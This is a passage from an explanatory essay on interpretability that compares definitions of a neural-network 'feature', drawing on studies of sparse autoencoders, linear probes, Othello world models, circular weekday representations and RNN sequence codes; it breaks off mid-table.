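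Many latents lack a good label. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability researchers each sort about 90 to 100 latents from one sparse autoencoder by hand, then used a classifier to extend their judgements to the rest of its 16,384 latents. They estimated that automatic labels explained between 45% and 51% of the latents well. Most of the others seemed to have no coherent pattern for a label to describe. These percentages are rough because the classifier agreed with a reference set of 233 latents much less well than the experts did, though that set contained many hard cases.

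The scores may be a poor measure of the labels. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) traces the problem to the way software builds the fuzzing test. In stored tests for GPT-2 latents, the software marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages that did not activate the latent and 1.9 in passages that did. A rule based on the number of marks, and the number expected in non-activating passages, reached an accuracy of 0.969 without using any labels, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the labels. Chen does not show that published rankings of latents are wrong, and the labels contain some information. On passages without these clues, a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when given the right label, and 0.013 when given one from another latent.

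Even an accurate label may not describe anything that the network has learned. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and found that, in many settings, the label scores were similar to those for trained models. The latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. This may be because the text already has a sparse structure, which random weights largely preserve. If so, the label "the word 'serendipitous'" could be correct for a latent in a network that has learned nothing. The causal condition that Barez and colleagues impose helps exclude such cases, because a random network has no behaviour related to the word that an intervention could change.

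Better labelling would remove some of these failures. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built AI agents that propose competing labels and test them with new prompts. The agents' labels were better than labels written in one attempt. But researchers still have to decide which descriptions should count as concepts, whichever labelling method they use.

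### Concepts have no fixed grain

In Bau and colleagues' dataset, a pixel on the leg of a black cat has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". People could also call it part of a mammal, a pet or a particular cat. People can understand all of these descriptions, so the definition gives us no reason to choose one. It is also unclear whether a network with separate neurons for poodles and terriers has a feature for dogs.

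Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, found both broad and narrow concepts in the same layer. They decomposed activation vectors into patterns shared by groups of neurons, then applied the same method to those patterns. Separate patterns for JavaScript and Python combined into a broader one for programming. All three have good names, so whether we count one feature, two or three depends on which levels we include.

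Natural language is also vague. Huang and colleagues ask whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003, and note that explanations often need further explanation. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced ordinary sentences with a structured language for describing patterns in text. The resulting labels were as accurate as ordinary ones and more consistent. This approach makes labels more precise, but it doesn't determine whether "dog" or "poodle" is the right level of generality.

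A more serious problem is that people can describe almost anything. In the *DECODE* study, one expert found a latent that seemed to respond to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except for "state", which had its own latent. This category is easy to understand but looks arbitrary. "Cats or cars" is just as easy to understand, so the definition does not exclude the mixture that Elhage and colleagues wanted to exclude. Requiring a single word would also rule out "left-facing curve", one of their standard examples of a feature. The definition therefore needs to specify which describable things are concepts, and it may have to refer to the network's own structure to do so.

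### Structure that nobody has named

A search that starts from human labels can return only features that people can name. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron scores badly if it matches a concept missing from their dataset, which makes it look the same as a neuron with no pattern. Concept vectors and probes have the same limitation. Automatic labelling starts from the network instead, but the labeller has to answer in words, and a latent it cannot describe gets a low score. So even if every feature researchers find has a name, this is weak evidence that networks have only nameable features.

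The AlphaFold example suggests that networks may also have features that people cannot name. Under the plain definition, a chemical structure that the network relied on would not count as a feature until a chemist understood it, even though the network had not changed.

Research on a similar network shows how hard such cases are to identify. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an odd-one-out test on 141 latents from Boltz-1, which also predicts protein structures. For each latent, the evaluator had to pick out the one example in five that did not come from a place where the latent was active. The evaluator did significantly better than chance on 61 latents. Some of the other 80 may be noise, and others may respond to real structure that the evaluator did not recognise, but the test cannot distinguish between these two possibilities. The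 sample also covered only latents within a certain range of activation frequency.

Someone could defend the definition by including concepts that people would understand after enough study. AlphaFold's structure could then already be a feature. But failing to name something would no longer show that it was not a feature, because a chemist with the right expertise might still name it later. The broad notion of a concept in the survey by Barez and colleagues has a similar problem, since we would need a way to recognise a reusable unit of information without describing it. The test by Tian and colleagues comes closer to this because it needs no label, but it still relies on a language model and human raters to decide which passages are alike.

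### Why safety researchers want names

A different defence is that safety work needs concepts people can act on. Barez and colleagues discuss using a model's internal representations to monitor it, steer its behaviour and remove dangerous knowledge. These uses usually begin with something people already care about. An engineer who wants an alarm for deception has to decide what counts as deception, and a list of unlabelled latents does not help with that. For this purpose it makes sense to look for nameable features first, even if the network has many others.

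But Barez and colleagues also say that looking inside a model is especially necessary for verifying that it lacks some capability. A list of nameable features is not enough for this, because the capability might come from internal structure that nobody has described. People also don't always need to name a latent to use it. If an unlabelled latent reliably activated shortly before a model made dangerous mistakes, engineers could use it as an alarm even if they didn't yet understand what it represented.

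## Is a feature a direction in activation space?

A feature defined as a direction does not need a name. A protein model could have a direction for a chemical structure that no chemist recognises, and researchers could still measure how far each activation vector extends along it. The definition also suits how neural networks compute. A neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, which measures how far the input vector extends along the direction set by its weights. A neuron in the next layer can therefore measure a feature in one step.

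Early evidence that features are directions came from word embeddings, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". Many other analogies don't fit this pattern. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of embeddings, GloVe, solved 75% of such analogies in an early test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

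### Adding features together

The definition usually comes with a formula for the activation vector **x**:

**x** = *f*₁**v**₁ + *f*₂**v**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**v**ₙ

Each **v** is the direction of one feature, and each *f* is that feature's strength for the current input. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) restates the superposition hypothesis of Elhage and colleagues in this form, with the added condition that most strengths are zero for any one input.

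Suppose "dog" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "outdoors" has the direction (0.8, −0.6). A picture with a dog strength of 5 and an outdoors strength of 10 produces 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 10 × (0.8, −0.6) = (11, −2). To recover the dog strength, we take the dot product of this vector with the dog direction, which gives 0.6 × 11 − 0.8 × 2 = 5. The answer is exact because the two directions are perpendicular. If their dot product were 0.1 instead, we would get 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6, because the outdoors feature would add 1 to the result.

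Researchers who use the formula assume that features combine by addition, so a given amount of "dog" contributes the same vector whatever else is in the picture. They also treat a feature's strength as the length of its vector, so moving further along the dog direction should indicate more dog, or more certainty about a dog, and never something different. Those who use it to list features one by one also assume that we can understand each feature on its own.

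Wattenberg and Viégas call this a "bag of features" model and doubt that it is complete. They point out that most computer programs use data structures far more complex than a bag of items. The binding problem is one reason for doubt, since a sum of colours and shapes doesn't record which colour goes with which shape.

### Word pairs, probes and steering

Researchers mean several things when they say that a network represents a concept linearly. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three:

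- The differences between paired words, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", all point the same way.
- A linear probe can measure the concept, for example by predicting whether the next word will be French.
- Adding a vector to the model's activations, which researchers call steering, changes the concept in the output without changing others.

The last step of a language model connects these ideas. The model turns the text so far into a vector λ and has another vector γ for each word in its vocabulary. The probability that a word comes next is proportional to exp(λ · γ), where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If we divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and take the logarithm, we get λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). So if all the female-minus-male differences point the same way, we can use that direction as a probe, because measuring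 λ along it gives the log odds for every such pair, up to a scale factor that depends on the pair.

Steering instead adds a vector to λ. A vector that changes "king" to "queen" but not to the French "roi" must raise λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) and leave λ · (γ(roi) − γ(king)) unchanged. Its dot product with the gender difference must therefore be positive, and its dot product with the language difference must be zero. These conditions do not require the steering vector to point in the same direction as the gender difference.

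Whether two directions are perpendicular depends on how we measure angles, which the model's outputs don't determine. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every γ and halve the first coordinate of every λ. Every product λ · γ stays the same, and so does every probability. But if the γ differences for gender and language were (1, 1) and (1, −1), they would change to (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are no longer perpendicular.

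Park and colleagues therefore chose a different inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. Under their inner product, concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, must be perpendicular. They proved that, under suitable assumptions, any inner product that meets this requirement matches each concept's word-difference vector with its steering vector. In their experiments they used ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ = *a*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*b*, where *C* is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. They acknowledge that other inner products also meet the requirement and that they have no principle for choosing among them.

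This unification covers less than the general claim that features are directions. Park's theorems apply only to a model's last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. The theorems also require concepts with natural opposites, which excludes concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A follow-up by Park and others, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the approach to concepts such as "is an animal". Another critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reports that the perpendicular directions in these papers appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. That weakens the evidence, since even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

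Probes and steering vectors are also different kinds of mathematical object. If we double the first coordinate of every activation vector in a layer, the first coordinate of a steering vector must double to have the same effect, but the first weight of a probe must halve to give the same reading. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. It gives the example of a well-known study of how language models refuse requests, which used one list of numbers in two ways. The researchers added it to activations, where its length matters, and also removed the activations' component along its line, where only its direction matters. Both interventions worked, but reporting them as evidence for a single "refusal direction" hides the difference between these two uses.

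### The weak and strong hypotheses

Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) distinguishes two forms of the linear representation hypothesis that researchers often conflate. The weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses are represented linearly, and the strong form is that all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak form well supported but the strong form much more speculative, because we can learn little from even a long list of linear features about what is missing from it.

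Lee and colleagues list many such features, including the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and political perspective. But they think the weak form barely qualifies as a hypothesis, because if someone finds a feature that isn't a direction, a defender can say it wasn't one of the "some". They propose testing one claim at a time, for a specified model, layer, feature and dataset. The feature counts as linearly represented if a linear readout of that layer predicts it on those data with an error below a chosen limit. The claim that the network uses the representation is separate, and testing it requires an intervention. Claims of linear representation can be disproved when they are this specific. For example, one study in the survey found linear relations between countries and their capitals, but not between companies and their chief executives, apparently because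 companies and their chief executives appear together less often in the training text.

Smith's main target, the "strong feature hypothesis", combines the strong form with the assumption that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. The essay argues against it partly with the example of a chess program that chooses a move after searching many moves ahead. The program has to represent its choice somewhere, but it may have no internal state that represents the reasons. In a later review, Smith wrote that the essay should have been worded more confidently, and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. Smith also raised the objection that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. Smith thought this had probably always been enough to refute versions that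 include human-understandable meanings. Smith found the claim about directions alone more defensible, but remained sceptical of it.

The chess example counts against the strong form only if unrepresented reasons are features. Someone who thinks features are always explicit internal states could accept everything Smith says about the program and still hold that all its features are directions. But a complete list of its features would then leave out some of what determines the program's behaviour.

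### Every direction qualifies

If every direction is a feature, then "cat plus car" is a feature too. The sum formula doesn't exclude such mixtures, because "cat" and "car" can themselves be written as sums of mixtures. So the definition needs a rule for which directions count as features.

Requiring a direction to separate inputs with some property from inputs without it still admits too many directions. In a layer with 512 dimensions, a linear probe can separate any 513 activation vectors into any two groups, unless the vectors all lie in one hyperplane. A researcher could therefore label 513 pictures by tossing a coin and find a direction that matches every label. That direction would fail when tested on new pictures, but the "cat plus car" direction would pass, since new pictures of cats and cars would also lie far along it.

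Sparse autoencoders and other learned dictionaries select directions so that each activation vector can be written as a weighted sum of a few of them. Other approaches select directions that later layers use. In both cases, features take the form of directions, but which directions count as features depends on an additional criterion.

### Black or white, mine or theirs

Even when researchers have chosen a property to look for, whether it appears linear can depend on how they describe it. A well-known example involves Othello, a game in which two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Players who trap a line of their opponent's discs flip them to their own colour.

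In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from 20 million random games of Othello. Nobody told the model the rules or that there was a board, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To find out whether the model kept track of the board, they trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did little better on this model than on an untrained one, while small neural networks used as probes were nearly perfect. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

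Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained model and changed the labels. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes now worked almost perfectly:

| Labels for each square | Probe | Lowest error in any layer |
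|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% |
| Black, white, empty | Small neural network | 1.7% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 0.4% |

The first two figures are from Li and colleagues. The third is from Nanda and colleagues, who list an even higher error of 25% for linear probes on colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracy for "mine or theirs", up to 99.5%.

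Colour is harder to read because it depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is mine and black is about to move, or if it is theirs and white is about to move. This is the same pattern as "blue square or red circle", which a neuron could not pick out from separate codes for colour and shape. So if the model has one direction for whose disc it is and another for whose turn it is, no single direction gives the disc's colour, but a nonlinear probe can combine the two to find it.

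Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model used these directions. They pushed its activations along the "mine" or "theirs" direction for a square and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left unchanged. Li and colleagues' more complicated nonlinear method averaged 0.12 errors.

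A defender of the linear representation hypothesis can count this as a success, since looking for a linear description led to a simpler account of the model and an effective way to change its predictions. A critic can reply that if researchers may redescribe a property whenever it turns out not to be linear, no result will count against the hypothesis. Here the redescription seems justified, because the new description is simple and the intervention gave separate evidence for it. But under the direction definition, "this disc is black" is then not a feature of the model, although people can easily name it and a nonlinear probe can detect it.

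### Days on a circle

If a network represents the days of the week in a circle, no single direction can represent all their positions. Engels and colleagues wanted to distinguish shapes that are genuine multidimensional features from those that are several simpler features side by side. They call a feature reducible if we can shift and rotate its space so that it splits into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way, and breeds of dog in the second. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

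A circle passes this test. A point's horizontal position limits its height to at most two values, so the two coordinates are not independent. Rotating the circle doesn't make them independent, because it looks the same from every angle. Real activations are messier, so Engels and colleagues used two scores instead of a yes-or-no answer. One measures how much information the coordinates share under the rotation that makes them most independent, and the other measures how many points fit in a narrow band around zero.

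Engels et al. searched GPT-2 by grouping sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions, then scoring the shape each group produced. The circles for days, months and years, which they had already spotted by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups. They also found circles for days and months in the larger Mistral 7B.

The circles affect some models' answers. Engels and colleagues gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems about days and 125 of 144 about months, while Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. They then replaced the model's position on the circle with the position for another day and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole vector. But having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can do the task. GPT-2 has circles too, but solved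 only 8 problems about days and 10 about months.

Finding a circle also doesn't show how a model does the calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds six to eight using the same mechanism as for ordinary base-ten addition, gets 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places around its circle of months. This is compatible with the results of the interventions by Engels and colleagues, because the model could read the starting month from the circle and do the addition elsewhere.

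These results are evidence against the claim that every feature is a single direction, but not against the claim that features combine by addition. A circle lies in a plane, and contributions from different planes can be added just like contributions from different lines. Engels and colleagues propose keeping the sum but replacing each strength in the formula with a short list of numbers and each direction with a small set of directions.

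### Onions

Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and store what they have read in a single activation vector, provide a more radical counterexample. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained such networks to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. Even the smallest network repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly.

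Csordás and colleagues expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace, with one group of directions for the first symbol, another for the second and so on. To test this, they tried to change chosen symbols by replacing the contents of the relevant subspaces. They ran a second test for subspaces that store pairs of neighbouring symbols. Both tests worked in large networks and failed in the smallest. A third intervention, which assumes that networks mark position by magnitude, succeeded in networks of every size:

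| Dimensions in the network | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Position as magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In a simplified version of the magnitude code, each symbol has one direction, and the symbol's position in the sequence sets how much that direction is scaled. The network might store the sequence C, A, B as 1 × **C** + 0.1 × **A** + 0.01 × **B**. **C** is the largest part, so the network outputs C first. It then subtracts **C**, which leaves **A** as the largest part, and repeats the process. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. This code saves space because the smallest networks need directions for only 30 symbols, rather than for every combination of symbol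 and position.

The onion representation is still a sum of vectors, but the scale of each vector encodes where its symbol comes in the sequence, not how much of something is present. A smaller multiple of **A** means that A comes later. The sequence A, B, A is stored as 1.01 × **A** + 0.1 × **B**, where the 1.01 combines the facts that A is first and that A is third. No single direction encodes which symbol is second.

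This refutes the strong hypothesis as a claim about all neural networks, but its importance for large language models is less clear. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and an onion representation suits tasks that recall items in order better than tasks that need any item at any time. The magnitude intervention also works on large networks that have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't show that a network relies on an onion representation. The evidence for the smallest networks is convincing mainly because the linear interventions fail there.

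### Curves through activation space

Since 2025, researchers have described more features as manifolds, which are curves, surfaces or their higher-dimensional counterparts. The survey by Lee and colleagues includes spirals for numbers in three language models and for the periodic table in a fourth. Researchers usually draw these shapes by connecting a limited number of points, and the network may not use the stretches in between.

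Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the gaps between days on the circle of weekdays. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activation vectors for each day and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then moved the model's activations around the curve in equal steps at an early layer and measured the effect near the end of the network. The model's state changed little near each day and quickly between days, whereas we might expect each step to have a similar effect if the curve represented time continuously. Earlier work had found smooth changes, but Gupta and colleagues saw them only when they moved the activations at a late layer, where the network has little computation left.

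Gupta and colleagues also looked for something the gaps between days might represent. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, which suggests that positions between days could stand for times of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but for clock times it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. When the model had to predict the hour at which a train leaves, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large movement in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

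When a sentence was uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to the line from the centre of the circle to one of the two days, rather than in the gap between them. It moved inwards as the sentence became less certain. So the model's weekdays look more like seven spokes than a ring, where each spoke corresponds to a day and the distance along it to confidence. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays may be a special case because there are only seven of them, and that continuous features such as colour could behave differently.

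### Covering a curve with directions

A defender of the direction definition can reply that many directions together can cover a curve. Sparse autoencoders tend to do this. Engels and colleagues explain that an autoencoder could rebuild a circle exactly from two directions, but both would have to be active for almost every point. Training penalises that, so the autoencoder is likely to learn many directions spread around the circle, each covering a short stretch.

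This reply works fairly well for the weekdays, since seven directions would match the seven spokes. But the directions are far from perpendicular. Neighbouring spokes are about 51° apart on average, so an activation of strength 1 for Monday also extends about 0.6 along the direction for Tuesday. We therefore can't interpret the reading for one day without looking at the others.

The drawback is greater if the network uses the whole curve. Suppose we place *n* directions evenly around a circle of radius 1 and approximate each point using only the nearest one. The worst error is sin(180°/*n*), which is 0.31 for 10 directions and 0.03 for 100. Halving the error takes about twice as many directions, or about four times as many for a curved surface. The number of features therefore depends on how much error the researcher accepts, and a list of features doesn't record which ones are neighbours.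 The reply also weakens the strong hypothesis. If we allowed one direction for every activation vector, we could cover any shape, so the hypothesis would rule nothing out.

Counting the whole circle as one two-dimensional feature avoids this problem and keeps the order of the days. But activation space contains infinitely many planes, as it does directions, so this definition also needs a way to select some of them. The test for irreducible features selects them using statistics, such as which parts of a representation vary independently and which are never active together. Those statistics depend on the inputs as well as the network, so a different collection of text could give a different set of features.

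## Is a feature a sparse latent variable of the data?

Under this definition, features are the hidden factors behind the data, such as the presence of a dog in a picture. They are sparse because any one picture contains only a few of the thousands of things that pictures can contain. Statisticians call them latent variables because we have to infer them from the pictures we observe.

Unlike the definition based on directions, this one gives us a reason to choose "cat" over "cat plus car". Suppose cats and cars each appear in a few pictures and rarely appear together. With a dictionary that contains "cat" and "car", we can describe a picture of a cat using one item. With a dictionary that contains the mixtures "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", we need half of each. Both dictionaries can describe every picture, but the first usually uses fewer items.

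Plotting activation vectors in two dimensions also shows the difference. If the amounts of cat and car followed independent bell curves of equal width, and their directions were perpendicular, the points would form a round cloud. The cloud would look the same from every angle, so no pair of directions would stand out. But if each amount is usually zero, most points away from the origin lie on two lines through it, which are the cat and car directions.

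### Sparse coding of natural images

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, used this idea to explain why simple cells in the visual cortex respond to bars and edges. They described each small patch of an image as a weighted sum of basic patterns:

*I*(*x*, *y*) = *a*₁*φ*₁(*x*, *y*) + *a*₂*φ*₂(*x*, *y*) + …

Here *I*(*x*, *y*) is the brightness at one point, each *φ* is a pattern that stays the same for all images, and each *a* is the amount of that pattern in the current image. Their algorithm searched for patterns and amounts that minimise

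(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × [*S*(*a*₁/σ) + *S*(*a*₂/σ) + …]

The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalises activity that is spread over many patterns, λ sets the weight of this penalty, and σ is a scaling constant. One version of the penalty is *S*(*x*) = log(1 + *x*²). With σ = 1, the total penalty is about 0.69 for amounts of 1 and 0, and about 0.81 for amounts of 0.71 and 0.71, although the squares add up to about 1 in both cases.

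Olshausen and Field first tested the algorithm on artificial images they had built from known sparse patterns, and it recovered those patterns. They then trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. Most came to resemble short edges or bars, each with its own place, angle and scale, much like the patterns that excite simple cells. Principal components analysis, an older method that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation, had produced patterns that spread across the whole patch.

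The algorithm had no information about edges or the brain, so its result is good evidence that sparsity can reveal structure in data. But these patterns are causes only in a loose sense, because they add together, while real objects hide one another.

### The sparse autoencoder

In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the same idea to the activation vectors of language models. A basic sparse autoencoder processes an activation vector **x** in two steps:

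**f** = ReLU(*E* **x** + **b**)

**x̂** = *D* **f** + **c**

For each latent, the encoder uses a row of the matrix *E* to measure how far **x** extends along a direction. It then adds an offset from **b** and applies ReLU, which gives a list **f** with one non-negative activity for each latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's own direction, a column of *D*, by its activity and adds the results to a fixed vector **c**. The sum **x̂** is the reconstruction.

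Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise a loss, which in the simplest version is

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction, so it rewards accuracy. Minimizing this term alone would not guarantee informative latents, because an autoencoder with two latents for each coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative values, could copy every vector exactly. The second term penalizes total activity, which pushes many latents to zero. Raising λ makes the description sparser but less accurate. Researchers also fix the length of each decoder direction at one. Otherwise training could halve every activity and double the length of every direction, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

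Newer versions enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the *k* most active latents for each input instead of penalizing activity. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per input across a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

### Causes of what?

"Sparse latent variable of the data" could refer to:

- a cause of the inputs, such as the dog in front of the camera;
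- a cause of the activation vectors, meaning one of the components that add up to them;
- an item in a trained autoencoder's dictionary.

The latent variables of the data, the variables a network represents, and the components an autoencoder finds in its activations may not match. A network that classifies pictures as cats or cars might discard all information about the weather, although the weather affects the pictures. A language model's activations might include a partial result in a calculation, which is not a hidden cause of the text. An autoencoder might miss components that are present in the activations.

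Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tried to connect all three. In their model, latent variables produce the data and the network turns the data into activation vectors. They argue that activations should depend linearly on the variables if all the variables matter for the network's task and the network preserves the information about them. Under further conditions, including sparsity, sparse coding can then recover the variables. To illustrate, they added an image network's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the network's vector for a picture of both. They found the same effect across ten examples, but not when they added the pictures' pixels instead of the vectors.

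Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a true generative process is controversial, "akin to positing the existence of an ideal Platonic reality". The assumption is easier to accept for photographs than for text. A dog helps cause a photograph of a dog, but it is less clear whether a formal tone helps cause a contract's wording or just describes it.

Even when activation vectors do have sparse causes, an autoencoder may not find them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial vectors in a 100-dimensional space by adding up directions from a known list of 3,200, with an average of 20 active at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

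When all the directions were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, so the vectors contained enough information to identify them. The other three types found almost none, although each accounted for about 67% of the variation in the vectors. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. In a more realistic test, where some directions were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common directions. Each of the four accounted for about 71% of the variation. A fairly accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true components.

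### When can we recover hidden causes?

Researchers in causal representation learning also assume that true latent variables produce the data, but they try to prove under what conditions the data determine those variables. Joshi and colleagues explain that such proofs usually leave the variables' order and scale undetermined, because the data don't show which variable comes first or what units it has. Recovery is impossible without further assumptions, and the proofs typically require data in which the latent variables have changed in several different ways.

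Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under their assumptions, the autoencoder provably recovers the concepts that vary. But if sentiment and topic always change together, it can't separate them, even with longer training on the same kind of data, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that an ordinary sparse autoencoder provides evidence of one sparse way to reconstruct the training data, and that showing it is the only way requires a further argument. They note that nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, and they prefer to ask what researchers can discover through the interactions available to them. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) studies the properties of the best dictionaries without assuming that sparse causes produced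 the data.

### Larger dictionaries have different latents

Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. One explanation is that small dictionaries merge several true features because they don't have room for all of them. If so, a large enough dictionary might find the complete set.

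In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and measured the effect on the reconstruction. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it captured information the smaller autoencoder had missed. If it made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already captured.

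Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657, including one for "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smallest, so the smallest dictionary was incomplete. But some latents in larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those smaller-dictionary latents.

The loss can favour such combinations. Suppose "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions, and a blue square produces the vector (1, 1). Separate latents for blue and square would each have an activity of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" latent along (0.71, 0.71) would have an activity of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the combined latent if the dictionary has room for it. A large dictionary can therefore learn latents that don't match the separate causes of the data, even if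 colour and shape vary independently.

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" described each direction using an average of 4 items from a dictionary of 2,304. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. The parts resembled latents from smaller autoencoders trained directly on GPT-2. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

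These decompositions are meaningful but incomplete. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the decomposition of the Einstein latent may leave out something specific to him. Breaking a latent into parts also doesn't prove that the parts are more fundamental, since "cat" is itself half the sum of two mixtures. Still, the experiments are evidence against the hope that larger dictionaries simply get closer to one final list.

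### Same data, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders of the same dictionary size on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. They then paired the latents of two dictionaries so that the average similarity between partners was as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

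In the small language model Pythia 160M, two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents each had 42% of their latents in common. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in an average dictionary had no match in any other run. Some unmatched latents had good labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so we can't dismiss them all as noise.

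*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls agreement between runs a prerequisite for recovering true causes, since conflicting dictionaries can't all be correct. Agreement isn't sufficient, because if every run learned "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square", the results would be reproducible but wrong about the causes.

A more detailed study suggests that the disagreement has a pattern. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The proportions depended on how the autoencoder enforced sparsity:

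| Type of autoencoder | Average active latents | Variation explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
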